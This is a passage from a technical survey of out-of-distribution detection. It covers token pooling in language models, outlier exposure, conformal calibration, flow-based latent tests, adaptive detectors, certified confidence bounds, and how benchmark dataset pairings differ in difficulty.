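Recent work on language models improves scores in a different way. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, and an ordinary detector averages a text's vectors before computing a Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging can hide what distinguishes OOD texts. Suppose every ID text has the two token vectors $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and every OOD text has $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The average is $(0,0)$ for both kinds of text, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

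AP-OOD instead uses a weighted average $\bar z$. It weights each token $z_s$ in proportion to $e^{\beta w^\top z_s}$, where $w$ is a learned vector, and compares the pooled value $w^\top \bar z$ with the same value for the whole training set. In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and $w=(1,1)$, the pooled value is about 1.93 for ID texts and 0 for OOD texts. With $w=(1,0)$, it is about 0.76 for both. The repair therefore assumes that training on ID texts finds vectors $w$ that separate them from OOD texts.

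Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises news articles from the XSUM dataset. When detectors were set to accept 95% of ID texts, the best earlier method missed 27.8% of OOD texts, averaged over four OOD datasets, and this method missed 4.7%. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the hardest of the four, the share missed fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. On English–French translation, it fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so the assumption evidently held much better for summarisation.

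### Training on outliers

All the methods so far try to do without OOD examples. Outlier exposure, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2018, instead trains the classifier on an auxiliary set of images from outside the ID distribution and rewards it for being unsure about them. For a classifier with $K$ classes and class probabilities $f_k(x)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x)\Big].$$

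The second term is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. If $p$ is the ID density and $q$ the density of the outliers, the probabilities that minimise the whole loss are

$$f_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,P(y=k\mid x) + \alpha\,q(x)/K}{p(x)+\alpha\,q(x)}.$$

For a picture with an obvious label, the highest probability falls from 1 towards $1/K$ as $q/p$ grows, so the classifier's confidence now partly reflects how unfamiliar the picture is. But doubt about the label still lowers confidence. With $K=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$, an ID picture that could equally well belong to two classes has a confidence of 0.5, and so does an unambiguous picture that is 2.5 times as probable under the outliers as under the ID data. Where $p$ and $q$ are both zero, the loss does not constrain the output.

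Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using TIN-597, a collection of natural images, as outliers. This improved detection over ordinary training on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look nothing like the natural images in either training set. The formula implies the same explanation, since digits lie in the region that does not contribute to the loss.

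The training also lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points on pictures of the known classes that came from other sources or had added corruptions such as blur and fog. The exact minimiser adds the same amount to every class, so it would not change which class is most probable. The loss in accuracy therefore comes from how a real network learns and generalises, and other networks or a smaller $\alpha$ might lose less.

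A designer can also keep the known classes and add one for everything unseen. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A broader selection of examples would presumably cover more, but Li and colleagues object that in applications such as autonomous driving, the unfamiliar inputs differ each time, so no selection is sure to represent the next one.

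Hofmann and colleagues report that training with outliers also helps with text. Adding general web text to the training of AP-OOD improved its detection on summarisation, and adding more improved it further. They warn, however, that the learned boundary may be in the wrong place if these texts differ from the OOD texts met in use.

### Whether successful repairs compare two datasets

Zhang and Wischik argue that a detector should compare the ID distribution with a second distribution, because the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ gives the best possible ranking. In their view, many successful methods already do this, using a stand-in for the unknown OOD density $q$. They also propose defining the semantics of the ID data as whatever features the stand-in lacks.

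The argument applies directly to the background ratio, where $q$ is the model of altered images. It also applies to the complexity correction, which amounts to choosing $q(x) \propto 2^{-L(x)}$, so that each extra bit of compressed length halves an image's probability under $q$. In another method, $q$ is a model limited to small patches of an image, so the patterns shared by most images cancel. The argument also applies to the unseen class, because an ideal network's probability for that class is the probability that the input came from the outliers rather than the ID data. It applies less neatly to outlier exposure, whose score mixes the ratio with label uncertainty.

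Typicality tests and density-of-states estimation use no second dataset, but one can still write a test on a single statistic $T$ as a ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ by choosing $q(x) \propto p(x)/g(T(x))$, where $g$ is the ID density of $T$. Samples from this $q$ look like ID data except that $T$ is spread evenly over its range. This explains the results in 100 dimensions. Such a test suits the narrow cloud, which differs from the ID data only in how far its points are from the origin, but not the points on single axes, which differ in direction.

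SPEM does not use an explicit $q$ either, although its features come from a classifier trained on a much larger dataset than the ID data.

But almost any score $S$ can take this form, by setting $q(x) \propto e^{S(x)}p(x)$ whenever that can be normalised, so being able to write a method as a ratio is no evidence that it works. Writing it this way does let the designer check whether the implied $q$ resembles the inputs the detector will face.

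Zhang and Wischik report that Hendrycks and colleagues found real auxiliary images to be a better stand-in than altered ID images. They suspect this is because the auxiliary images are more like the OOD test sets, or partly overlap with them in content. If so, some of the improvement on benchmarks comes from having guessed the test data well. They call how to choose a single $q$ that works for many different OOD datasets "an open question".

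## Guarantees that hold under stated conditions

A designer who does not know the OOD distribution can still prove weaker guarantees about a detector. Held-out ID data are enough to limit false alarms. The designer can also limit misses, but only for OOD inputs from a region or a family of distributions specified in advance.

### Limiting false alarms with held-out data

A conformal p-value turns any score into a test with a known false-alarm rate. The designer sets aside $n$ ID inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and computes their scores. For a new input $x$, the p-value is

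$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means few calibration inputs look as unfamiliar as $x$. Suppose $x$ is ID and that $x$ and the $n$ calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. If there are no ties, the score of $x$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the p-value is equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \ldots, 1$. This gives $P(p(x) \le \alpha) \le \alpha$. Ties can only lower this probability.

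With 999 calibration inputs, a detector that flags $x$ when $p(x) \le 0.05$ flags it if at most 49 calibration scores equal or exceed the score of $x$. The score of $x$ is then among the 50 highest of 1,000, which has a probability of exactly 5% for an ID input. The proof works for any score and any ID distribution. It requires only held-out calibration inputs. A threshold of 0.05 needs at least 19 of them, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration inputs is $1/(n+1)$.

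This argument does not involve OOD inputs, so it does not limit how many of them a detector misses. For example, *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports that the likelihoods of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN. If a detector catches a share $t$ of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it catches at least that share at every higher rate, so its AUROC is at least $0.95t$. Here $t$ is at most 0.11, so a detector using these likelihoods misses at least 89% of SVHN images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

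The 5% limit is also an average over calibration sets, while a designer usually has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the rate varies. For a continuous score, the false-alarm rate that results from a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution,

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

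With $n=999$ calibration points and $\alpha=0.05$, the false-alarm rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across calibration sets. Nearly half of all calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about 8% give a rate above 6%. The relative spread scales as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ requires more calibration data to keep the same relative spread.

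Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold simultaneously, for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. The adjustment raises the p-values, which makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, one of their adjustments raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

When OOD inputs are rare, most flags can be false alarms even at a low false-alarm rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, to a chosen level $\alpha$. It sorts the p-values of $m$ test inputs and flags the inputs with the $r$ smallest, where $r$ is the largest number for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $r\alpha/m$. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, although these all depend on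 the same calibration set.

This limit can require a lot of calibration data. Suppose one of 1,000 test inputs is OOD and the designer wants at most 10% of flags to be false. To flag only that input, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. With 999, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. With fewer than 9,999, the procedure will usually flag nothing, which satisfies the limit but misses the OOD input.

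Sharing a calibration set can cause too many false alarms in the whole-batch tests that Garov and Chaudhuri suggested. Fisher's method adds up $-2\log p$ over the batch and compares the total with a cut-off that assumes independent p-values. A shared calibration set makes the p-values dependent, because if its scores happen to be low, every test input looks unfamiliar at once. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm on 20.5% of purely ID batches. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected cut-off that restores the 5% false-alarm rate.

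### Testing the latent vector of a flow

Conformal calibration works with any score, so the designer can look for one that misses fewer OOD inputs. Bomatter and colleagues build a score from a continuous normalizing flow, which turns an image into a latent vector $z$ by moving it along a learned velocity field. If the flow is exact and the image is ID, the entries of $z$ are independent draws from $N(0,1)$. A single 32 × 32 color image gives 3,072 entries, enough to test whether they look like such draws.

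The method, called SITN, uses two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the entries of $z$ and measures how far their distribution is from a standard normal. The second statistic tests whether the entries are correlated. It is the standard deviation of the power spectrum of $z$ (the strength of each frequency) divided by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent normal entries and higher if the entries form a pattern. SITN converts both statistics to ranks among calibration images and takes the higher rank as the score.

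These statistics detect both of the earlier counterexamples in 100 dimensions. The point $(10,0,\dots,0)$ has exactly the average log-density, but 99 zeros and a ten do not resemble draws from a normal distribution. Sorting the coordinates of a normal draw leaves the Anderson–Darling statistic unchanged but puts most of the spectrum's power at low frequencies. But SITN reduces an image to one number, so by the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, it cannot detect some other OOD distributions.

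The table gives AUROCs for the likelihood, density-of-states estimation and SITN, all computed from the same flows.

| Pairing (ID to OOD) | Likelihood | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.105 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.496 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
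| CelebA to SVHN | 0.179 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN does well on five of the six pairings without any OOD data, but it detects faces poorly when its flow is trained on animals and vehicles. With the same flow, it detects JPEG compression artefacts in CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.97, although these artefacts would rarely change what a picture shows. How well SITN detects a change therefore depends on the traces the change leaves in the latent vector, which may not reflect a change in content. SITN also flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds as OOD, because the flow does not turn them into normally distributed noise.

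A poor flow does not raise the false-alarm rate, since the calibration images go through the same flow, but it can cause more misses. Bomatter and colleagues split the calibration set, using one half to compute the ranks and the other to set the threshold. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets of $n$ images, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

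With $\alpha=\delta=0.05$ and the 5,000 reserved CIFAR-10 images, this bound on the false-alarm rate is 19.6%, which is too loose to be very useful, although the actual rate in the experiments was close to the nominal one. An ordinary conformal p-value gives a better guarantee. If half of the calibration set is used to fix the ranks, SITN becomes a fixed score, and calibrating on the other 2,500 images limits the average false-alarm rate to 5%.

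### When the ID data change

All these limits require new ID inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration set. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested what happens when they are not, using 96 combinations of encoders and datasets for images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19.4% on test data, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on held-out ID data. Part of this difference may arise because a network fits its training examples more closely than new ones, and a designer can avoid that part by calibrating on held-out data. But if the ID data change after deployment, the old calibration set no longer represents them, and the new inputs arrive without labels.

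Some detectors adapt by learning from these unlabelled inputs. One kind keeps a dictionary of inputs that it takes to be OOD, and treats new inputs as suspicious if they resemble the dictionary. If an ID input gets in by mistake, similar ID inputs look more suspicious and are more likely to get in too. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning and models it with the share $\rho$ of dictionary entries that are really ID. Across 4.3 million additions, the probability that a new entry was a mistake followed a straight line,

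$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho, \qquad a \approx 0.05,\quad b \approx 0.945.$$

The share of mistakes stops growing when $q(\rho)=\rho$, which gives $\rho = a/(1-b) \approx 0.91$. This matches the experiments, in which over 90% of the "OOD" dictionary ended up being ID. The problem was worst when OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, because the detector adds a fixed share of every batch to the dictionary, even when the whole batch is ID. For streams with at most 10% OOD inputs arriving in bursts, the AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than the same detector's without adaptation, and 0.114 lower when the experiment was repeated with new random seeds.

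To fix this, Balachandran adds an input to the dictionary only if its conformal p-value against a fixed set of ID inputs is very small (below about 0.006 in the main experiments), so the dictionary no longer affects what enters it. With batches of 64 inputs and a fixed set of 1,500, the expected number of ID inputs added by mistake is at most about 0.62 per batch, at 95% confidence. This bound holds whatever the dictionary contains, and even if an adversary picks the OOD inputs, as long as the ID inputs remain exchangeable with the fixed set. In the experiments, wrongly added ID inputs made up at most 11.1% of the dictionary in the standard configuration.

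The safeguard prevents the collapse but does not make adaptation useful. The protected detector ranks inputs with its original score, so its AUROC cannot change. It also allocates half of its false-alarm allowance to the dictionary, and it detected fewer OOD inputs than a detector that allocated the whole allowance to the original score. Balachandran reports a median loss of 11 percentage points.

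A separate method deals with changes in the ID data by resetting the threshold using recent inputs. Suppose a share $\pi$ of them is OOD. The ID inputs above a threshold $\tau$ are only some of all the inputs above it, so

$$(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{ID}}(S>\tau) \;\le\; P_{\text{stream}}(S>\tau).$$

If the designer knows that $\pi$ is at most $\pi_{\max}$, it is enough to choose $\tau$ so that the detector flags a share $\alpha(1-\pi_{\max})$ of the stream. For $\alpha=0.10$ and $\pi_{\max}=0.05$, that share is 9.5%. With 4,000 recent inputs and 95% confidence, a margin for sampling error lowers it to 7.5%. The certificate requires no assumption about the OOD scores, but the recent inputs must be independent draws from the detector's current input distribution.

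This simple rule suits only streams in which OOD inputs are rare. If half the inputs were OOD and the designer set $\pi_{\max}=0.5$, the detector would flag 5% of the stream, so it could catch at most a tenth of the OOD inputs even if its score separated them perfectly from the rest.

If no limit on $\pi$ is known, the method estimates one from the old calibration set. About half of the ID p-values should be above 0.5, so a shortage of large p-values suggests that some inputs are OOD. This estimate can be too low if some OOD inputs have ordinary scores. The estimate is still safe if the change in the ID data removes at least as many large p-values as the OOD inputs add, but Balachandran acknowledges that nobody can check this without labels.

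In 1,695 test runs, at most 10% of inputs were OOD and the old threshold gave clearly too many false alarms. The corrected threshold kept the false alarm rate below 10% in all of these runs, with an average of 4.2%. In the median run, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with held-out data from the current ID distribution.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Balachandran proves that some loss of detection is unavoidable without labels. Let $P$ be the distribution of scores in the training data and let $Q$ be its top 10%. Now consider two possible worlds:

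- In world A, the ID data have changed so that their scores follow the mixture $0.95P + 0.05Q$, and there are no OOD inputs.
- In world B, the ID scores still follow $P$, and 5% of inputs are OOD with scores from $Q$.

The unlabelled scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method that uses only these and the training scores behaves the same way in both. The share of inputs above the old 10% threshold is $0.95\times 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145$. In world A these inputs are all ID, so a detector that keeps false alarms at 10% can flag at most 0.10 out of this 0.145. In world B the OOD inputs are among those above the threshold and have the same score distribution as the others there, so the detector catches at most $0.10/0.145 = 69\%$ of the OOD inputs. With labels, it could keep the old threshold in world B and catch every OOD input.

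For a general share $\pi$ and false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the ceiling is

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.10$, the ceiling is 92% when 1% of inputs are OOD and 53% when 10% are. It applies only to methods whose guarantee must hold in world A, and only when the OOD inputs have the same scores as the most unusual ID inputs. If OOD inputs score higher than nearly all ID inputs, a method can exceed the ceiling. The 67% in the experiments is therefore not evidence that the corrected threshold is close to the best possible on those datasets, as Balachandran also notes.

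### Certified low confidence

A guarantee about misses has to restrict where OOD inputs can be. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, attach two density models to a classifier to prevent the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. Let $f_k(x)$ be the network's probability for class $k$ out of $K$, $p(x)$ a density fitted to ID images, $q(x)$ a density fitted to a large collection of other images, and $\lambda$ the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs. The combined model outputs

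$$c_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,f_k(x) + \lambda\,q(x)/K}{p(x)+\lambda\,q(x)}.$$

The ideal solution of outlier exposure has the same form, but its training loss does not constrain the output where neither dataset has any images. Meinke and Hein instead model $p$ and $q$ as mixtures of Gaussians, which have a known density everywhere. If every Gaussian in $q$ is wider than every Gaussian in $p$, the ratio $p/q$ tends to zero far from the training data, so every class probability approaches $1/K$. They give an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class probability exceeds $(1+\epsilon)/K$. This is stronger than a guarantee in the limit of infinite distance, such as the one Kristiadi and colleagues prove for their infinite-feature model.

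For example, suppose there are ten classes, $p$ is $N(0,1)$, $q$ is $N(0,4)$ (variance 4), and $\lambda=1$. Even if the network gives one class probability 1 at every input, the combined confidence is only 0.16 at $x=3$ and almost exactly 0.10 at $x=6$. At $x=0$ it is 0.70, so the model is also less confident on ID inputs. This drop in confidence nearly disappears in higher dimensions. With 100 dimensions, $p/q$ at a typical ID point is about $6.6\times 10^{13}$, so the combined prediction is almost the same as the network's.

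The densities also give a certificate for a whole ball of inputs. Within a distance $R$ of a point $x_0$, no input can be more than $R$ closer to a Gaussian's centre than $x_0$ is, or more than $R$ further away. Moving every centre of $p$ closer by $R$ gives an upper limit on $p$, and moving every centre of $q$ away by $R$ gives a lower limit on $q$. If $b$ is the ratio of these limits, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

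$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+Kb/\lambda}{1+b/\lambda}.$$

In the example, the certificate for all points within 1 of $x_0=6$ is 0.103. For all points within 2, it is 0.70, although the true maximum there is 0.104. The bound becomes loose because it combines the worst case for $p$ with the worst case for $q$, and these occur at opposite ends of the interval.

Meinke and Hein tested their method on images, using a distance measure that accounts for how pixels vary together. They found balls around random-noise images within which their model's confidence is guaranteed to stay below $1.1/K$, or 11% with ten classes. A detector that flags every input with confidence below 11% therefore catches every input in these balls, whatever distribution it comes from. They then searched the same balls for images that other detectors would mistake for ID. Every other method failed on at least one ID dataset,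 because it rated some image in a ball as more in-distribution than the median ID image.

The certificate is useful only where the Gaussians clearly favour $q$. If an image of a house number lies close to Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-10, the bound on the network's confidence may be near 1. The method also needs a set of outlier images, and Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images. The method does not change which class the network ranks highest. Meinke and Hein report that detection on ordinary benchmarks remained competitive with the best methods of the time.

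### Noise and robustness to small changes

An attacker can also slightly change an ordinary OOD image so that a detector accepts it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that defends against this by adding random noise to the image 25 times and taking the median of the resulting scores. ROSS also measures how much the scores vary, and treats an image as more familiar if its scores both look familiar and vary little.

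ROSS was tested on CIFAR-10 against several OOD datasets, with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Under attacks that make OOD images look familiar, the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell to 0.038. ROSS averaged 0.527, and the best combination of ROSS with another score reached 0.588. Both results are much higher, but still close to chance. For changes of up to 2/255, the ROSS variants scored between 0.777 and 0.810.

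These results cover particular attacks, and Stoica and colleagues claim only empirical resistance. Taking the median score over noisy copies of an image can also give a guaranteed bound. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker moves the image by a total distance of at most $r$, the median score after the attack lies between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantiles of the noisy scores before the attack. For $r=\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

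But many small pixel changes add up to a large distance. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves the image by $r = \sqrt{3072}\times 2/255 \approx 0.43$. ROSS uses $\sigma=0.1$, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, $r/\sigma$ is about 4.3. The certificate then depends on the highest or lowest seven in a million noisy scores, and 25 samples are too few to estimate these. For changes of 8/255, that share is below $10^{-60}$. More noise would make the certificate tighter, but Stoica and colleagues found that it also makes detection worse on unattacked images.

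### Limiting misses under a model of the OOD data

A designer who assumes a form for the OOD distribution can calculate the miss rate directly. Bomatter and colleagues state that they cannot control misses without an assumption about how the OOD data relate to the ID data. They then analyse the case where the latent vectors of OOD images follow $N(0,a^2I)$ instead of $N(0,I)$. Scaling all entries by the same factor leaves the spectrum statistic unchanged, so detection depends on the Anderson–Darling statistic.

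A simpler test uses the average squared entry of the latent vector. For ID vectors with 3,072 entries, this average has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.026. For OOD images with $a=1.1$, the mean is 1.21, about eight ID standard deviations higher, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses fewer than one in a million. If $a=1.01$, it misses about 87%. The designer can therefore guarantee almost no misses for every OOD distribution in this family with $a \ge 1.1$.

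The latent vectors of real OOD images need not follow a distribution of the form $N(0,a^2I)$. Bomatter and colleagues looked at the latent vectors of house-number images that SITN flagged and found that some had checkerboard patterns and others had large uniform patches, neither of which looks like scaled normal noise. SITN detects these images well, but the calculation for $N(0,a^2I)$ does not explain why.

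A similar calculation works for a classifier's features. Suppose the features of an ID class follow $N(\mu,I)$ in $d$ dimensions, OOD features follow $N(\nu,I)$, and the detector flags inputs whose squared distance from $\mu$ is large. If $\Delta$ is the distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$, the squared distance has mean $d$ and variance $2d$ for ID inputs, and mean $d+\Delta^2$ and variance $2d+4\Delta^2$ for OOD inputs. With normal approximations, keeping both false alarms and misses at 5% requires

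$$\Delta^2 \ge 1.645\left(\sqrt{2d}+\sqrt{2d+4\Delta^2}\right).$$

$\Delta$ must be at least about 8.0 for 128 features and about 10.8 for 512. Misses become rarer as $\Delta$ grows, so the guarantee also holds for every OOD mean beyond that distance, in any direction. Adding features makes the guarantee harder to achieve unless they also move the OOD data further away.

The assumption about $\Delta$ can fail completely. Li and colleagues' classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks produced almost the same features for dogs as for cats, so $\Delta$ would be close to zero and the detector would miss nearly 95% of the dogs. Its false-alarm rate would stay at 5%, so monitoring that rate would not reveal the problem.

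## Which dataset pairings are detected reliably

A designer needs OOD examples to measure how far OOD features lie from ID features. Benchmark pairings supply these examples, and detectors' scores on them range from almost perfect to worse than chance. Most of these scores are for photographs, but three papers add other kinds of data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) covers scanned documents and text as well as photographs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses medical images and photographs of factory products, where ink marks or colour charts were the unfamiliar element. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) covers networks that predict the properties of materials.

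The table combines some of their results with scores from earlier sections. Miss rates are measured at thresholds that accept 95% of ID inputs. An asterisk marks results from before 2025. The kNN detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest training examples in feature space, and the cosine detector uses the angle to the nearest one. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and 20 Newsgroups contains posts from internet discussion groups.

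| Kind | ID to OOD | Detector | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | CIFAR-10 to SVHN | Mahalanobis | AUROC 0.999 | Balachandran, 2026 |
| Far | CIFAR-10 to SVHN | MSP | AUROC 0.899* | Lee and colleagues, 2018 |
| Far, by likelihood | CIFAR-10 to SVHN | Flow likelihood | AUROC 0.105 | Bomatter and colleagues, 2026 |
| Far, by likelihood | CelebA to SVHN | Flow likelihood | AUROC 0.179 | Bomatter and colleagues, 2026 |
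| Far, by likelihood | SVHN to CIFAR-10 | Flow likelihood | AUROC 0.980 | Bomatter and colleagues, 2026 |
| Near | MNIST to Fashion-MNIST | MSP | AUROC 0.972* | Hein and colleagues, 2018 |
| Near | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Density of states | AUROC 0.569* | Morningstar and colleagues, 2020 |
| Near | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Better of Mahalanobis and kNN | AUROC 0.635 | Balachandran, 2026 |
| Near | ImageNet to ImageNet-OOD | MSP | 56% missed | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
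| Near | ImageNet to NINCO | Normalised Mahalanobis | 31.3% missed | Müller and Hein, 2025 |
| Text | SST-2 to AG News | Mahalanobis | AUROC 0.940 | Balachandran, 2026 |
| Text | SST-2 to Multi-NLI | Mahalanobis | AUROC 0.898 | Balachandran, 2026 |
| Text | XSUM to CNN and *Daily Mail* | AP-OOD | 12.9% missed | Hofmann and colleagues, 2026 |
| Text | 20 Newsgroups to its Mac hardware group | Better of Mahalanobis and kNN | AUROC 0.571 | Balachandran, 2026 |
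| Documents | Other document types to memos | Mahalanobis | AUROC 0.937 | Balachandran, 2026 |
| Industrial | Metal nuts to nuts with ink of a similar colour | kNN | AUROC 0.710 | Anthony and colleagues, 2026 |
| Industrial | Metal nuts to nuts with ink of a different colour | kNN | AUROC 0.369 | Anthony and colleagues, 2026 |
| Materials | Refractive index, average of 56 settings | Cosine | AUROC 0.569 | Yu and colleagues, 2026 |
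| Materials | Bulk modulus, average of 60 settings | Cosine | AUROC 0.505 | Yu and colleagues, 2026 |

Both the model and the detector vary across the rows, so the results can't be used to rank the datasets by difficulty. For CIFAR-10 to SVHN alone, the AUROC ranges from 0.105 to 0.999, so a pairing's difficulty depends on the model and the score as well as the two datasets.

### What the reliable pairings have in common

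The labels near-OOD and far-OOD are an imperfect guide to how hard a dataset is to detect. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls an OOD dataset near if it only adds new classes, and far if the style of the images obviously changes too. One would expect near-OOD datasets to be harder to detect because they are more like the ID data. *OpenOOD* counts Fashion-MNIST as near-OOD for MNIST because the two have similar backgrounds, but MSP separates them well.

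In a far pairing, the new images differ from the training images in both class and style, and the difference in style may matter more for detection. *ImageNet-OOD* compares the two effects using ImageNet-R, which shows known ImageNet classes in other styles, and its own dataset of new classes. It measures each image's distance from the closest ImageNet photograph, using a network trained without labels on a different photo collection, and splits both datasets into 100 groups by distance. Detection generally improved with distance, but at the same distance, newer detectors such as the energy score and ViM detected known classes in unfamiliar styles better than new classes.

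The researchers also found that the scores respond strongly to changes in style even when computed from random, untrained networks. Some of the success on far pairings may therefore require no knowledge of the ID classes. Image processing can create similar clues. Zhang and colleagues point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that resized versions of two popular OOD datasets, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, contain obvious resizing artefacts, which a detector could pick up without responding to the images' content.

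Inputs that look less like the training data are sometimes harder to detect, which is called the "invisible gorilla effect". Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using photographs without ink marks, and then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

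Two further experiments suggest that colour itself is responsible. Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the colour charts that appeared in some photographs, and most detectors still did better on lesion-coloured charts than on black ones. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they trained new networks on images with darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect.

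When the marks did not resemble the lesions, AUROC across 40 methods fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for those that use hidden features and 1.5 for those that use the classifier's output. Anthony and colleagues attribute the loss in feature-based methods to directions in feature space along which ID images already vary a lot, because distances such as Mahalanobis give those directions little weight. Missing these images matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 with black. The individual AUROCs are limited evidence because Anthony and colleagues report each method at its best setting, which a designer could not identify without OOD examples, and because the results for metal nuts rest on only 16 photographs with ink.

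Detection also depends on which dataset is ID. For likelihoods, which dataset has higher entropy explains much of the difference between detecting SVHN with CIFAR-10 as ID and the reverse. Classifier features can have a similar asymmetry. According to Balachandran, the score is low when CIFAR-100 is ID and CIFAR-10 is OOD because CIFAR-100's hundred narrow classes cover the broad categories of CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 images fall inside the region that CIFAR-100 features occupy. The two clouds in 100 dimensions have the same asymmetry.

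Reliable detection requires the network to give the two datasets different features and the detector's score to measure that difference. On CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a linear classifier trained on features from both datasets reached an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the two ordinary detectors reached 0.635. On the Mac hardware group, the figures were 0.91 and 0.57. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the ordinary detectors did almost as well as the classifier.

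### Pretraining on the "unseen" classes

Pretraining is one likely source of features that separate unseen classes from the training classes. Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, would probably separate dogs from cats even after fine-tuning on the same three classes. Dogs would still count as unseen in a benchmark, although the network had seen thousands of them during pretraining.

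This may have helped the ImageNet-21K models that did well on ImageNet-OOD, and also Kim and Yoon's method, which relies on an ImageNet classifier. Anthony and colleagues excluded models such as CLIP, which learn from very large sets of captioned images, because those models' pretraining data probably included the test datasets or similar images.

A score obtained this way is evidence about OOD classes that were in the network's pretraining data. A deployed system that uses the same pretrained network should detect the same classes about as well, but its performance could be much lower on a kind of object missing from that data. These comparisons do not measure how much lower, because the models also differ in size and training method. Isolating the effect would require pretraining the same network with and without the OOD classes.

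### Materials: failures of the detector and of the features

Yu and colleagues trained every network on ID data alone, so their benchmark avoids the problem of pretraining coverage. They used four kinds of graph neural network, which represent a material as a set of connected atoms, to predict five properties. They split the materials in 15 ways, either by composition (carbides against everything else, for example) or by crystal structure, and treated the larger group as ID and the smaller one as OOD. After they dropped combinations with too little OOD data, 264 settings remained.

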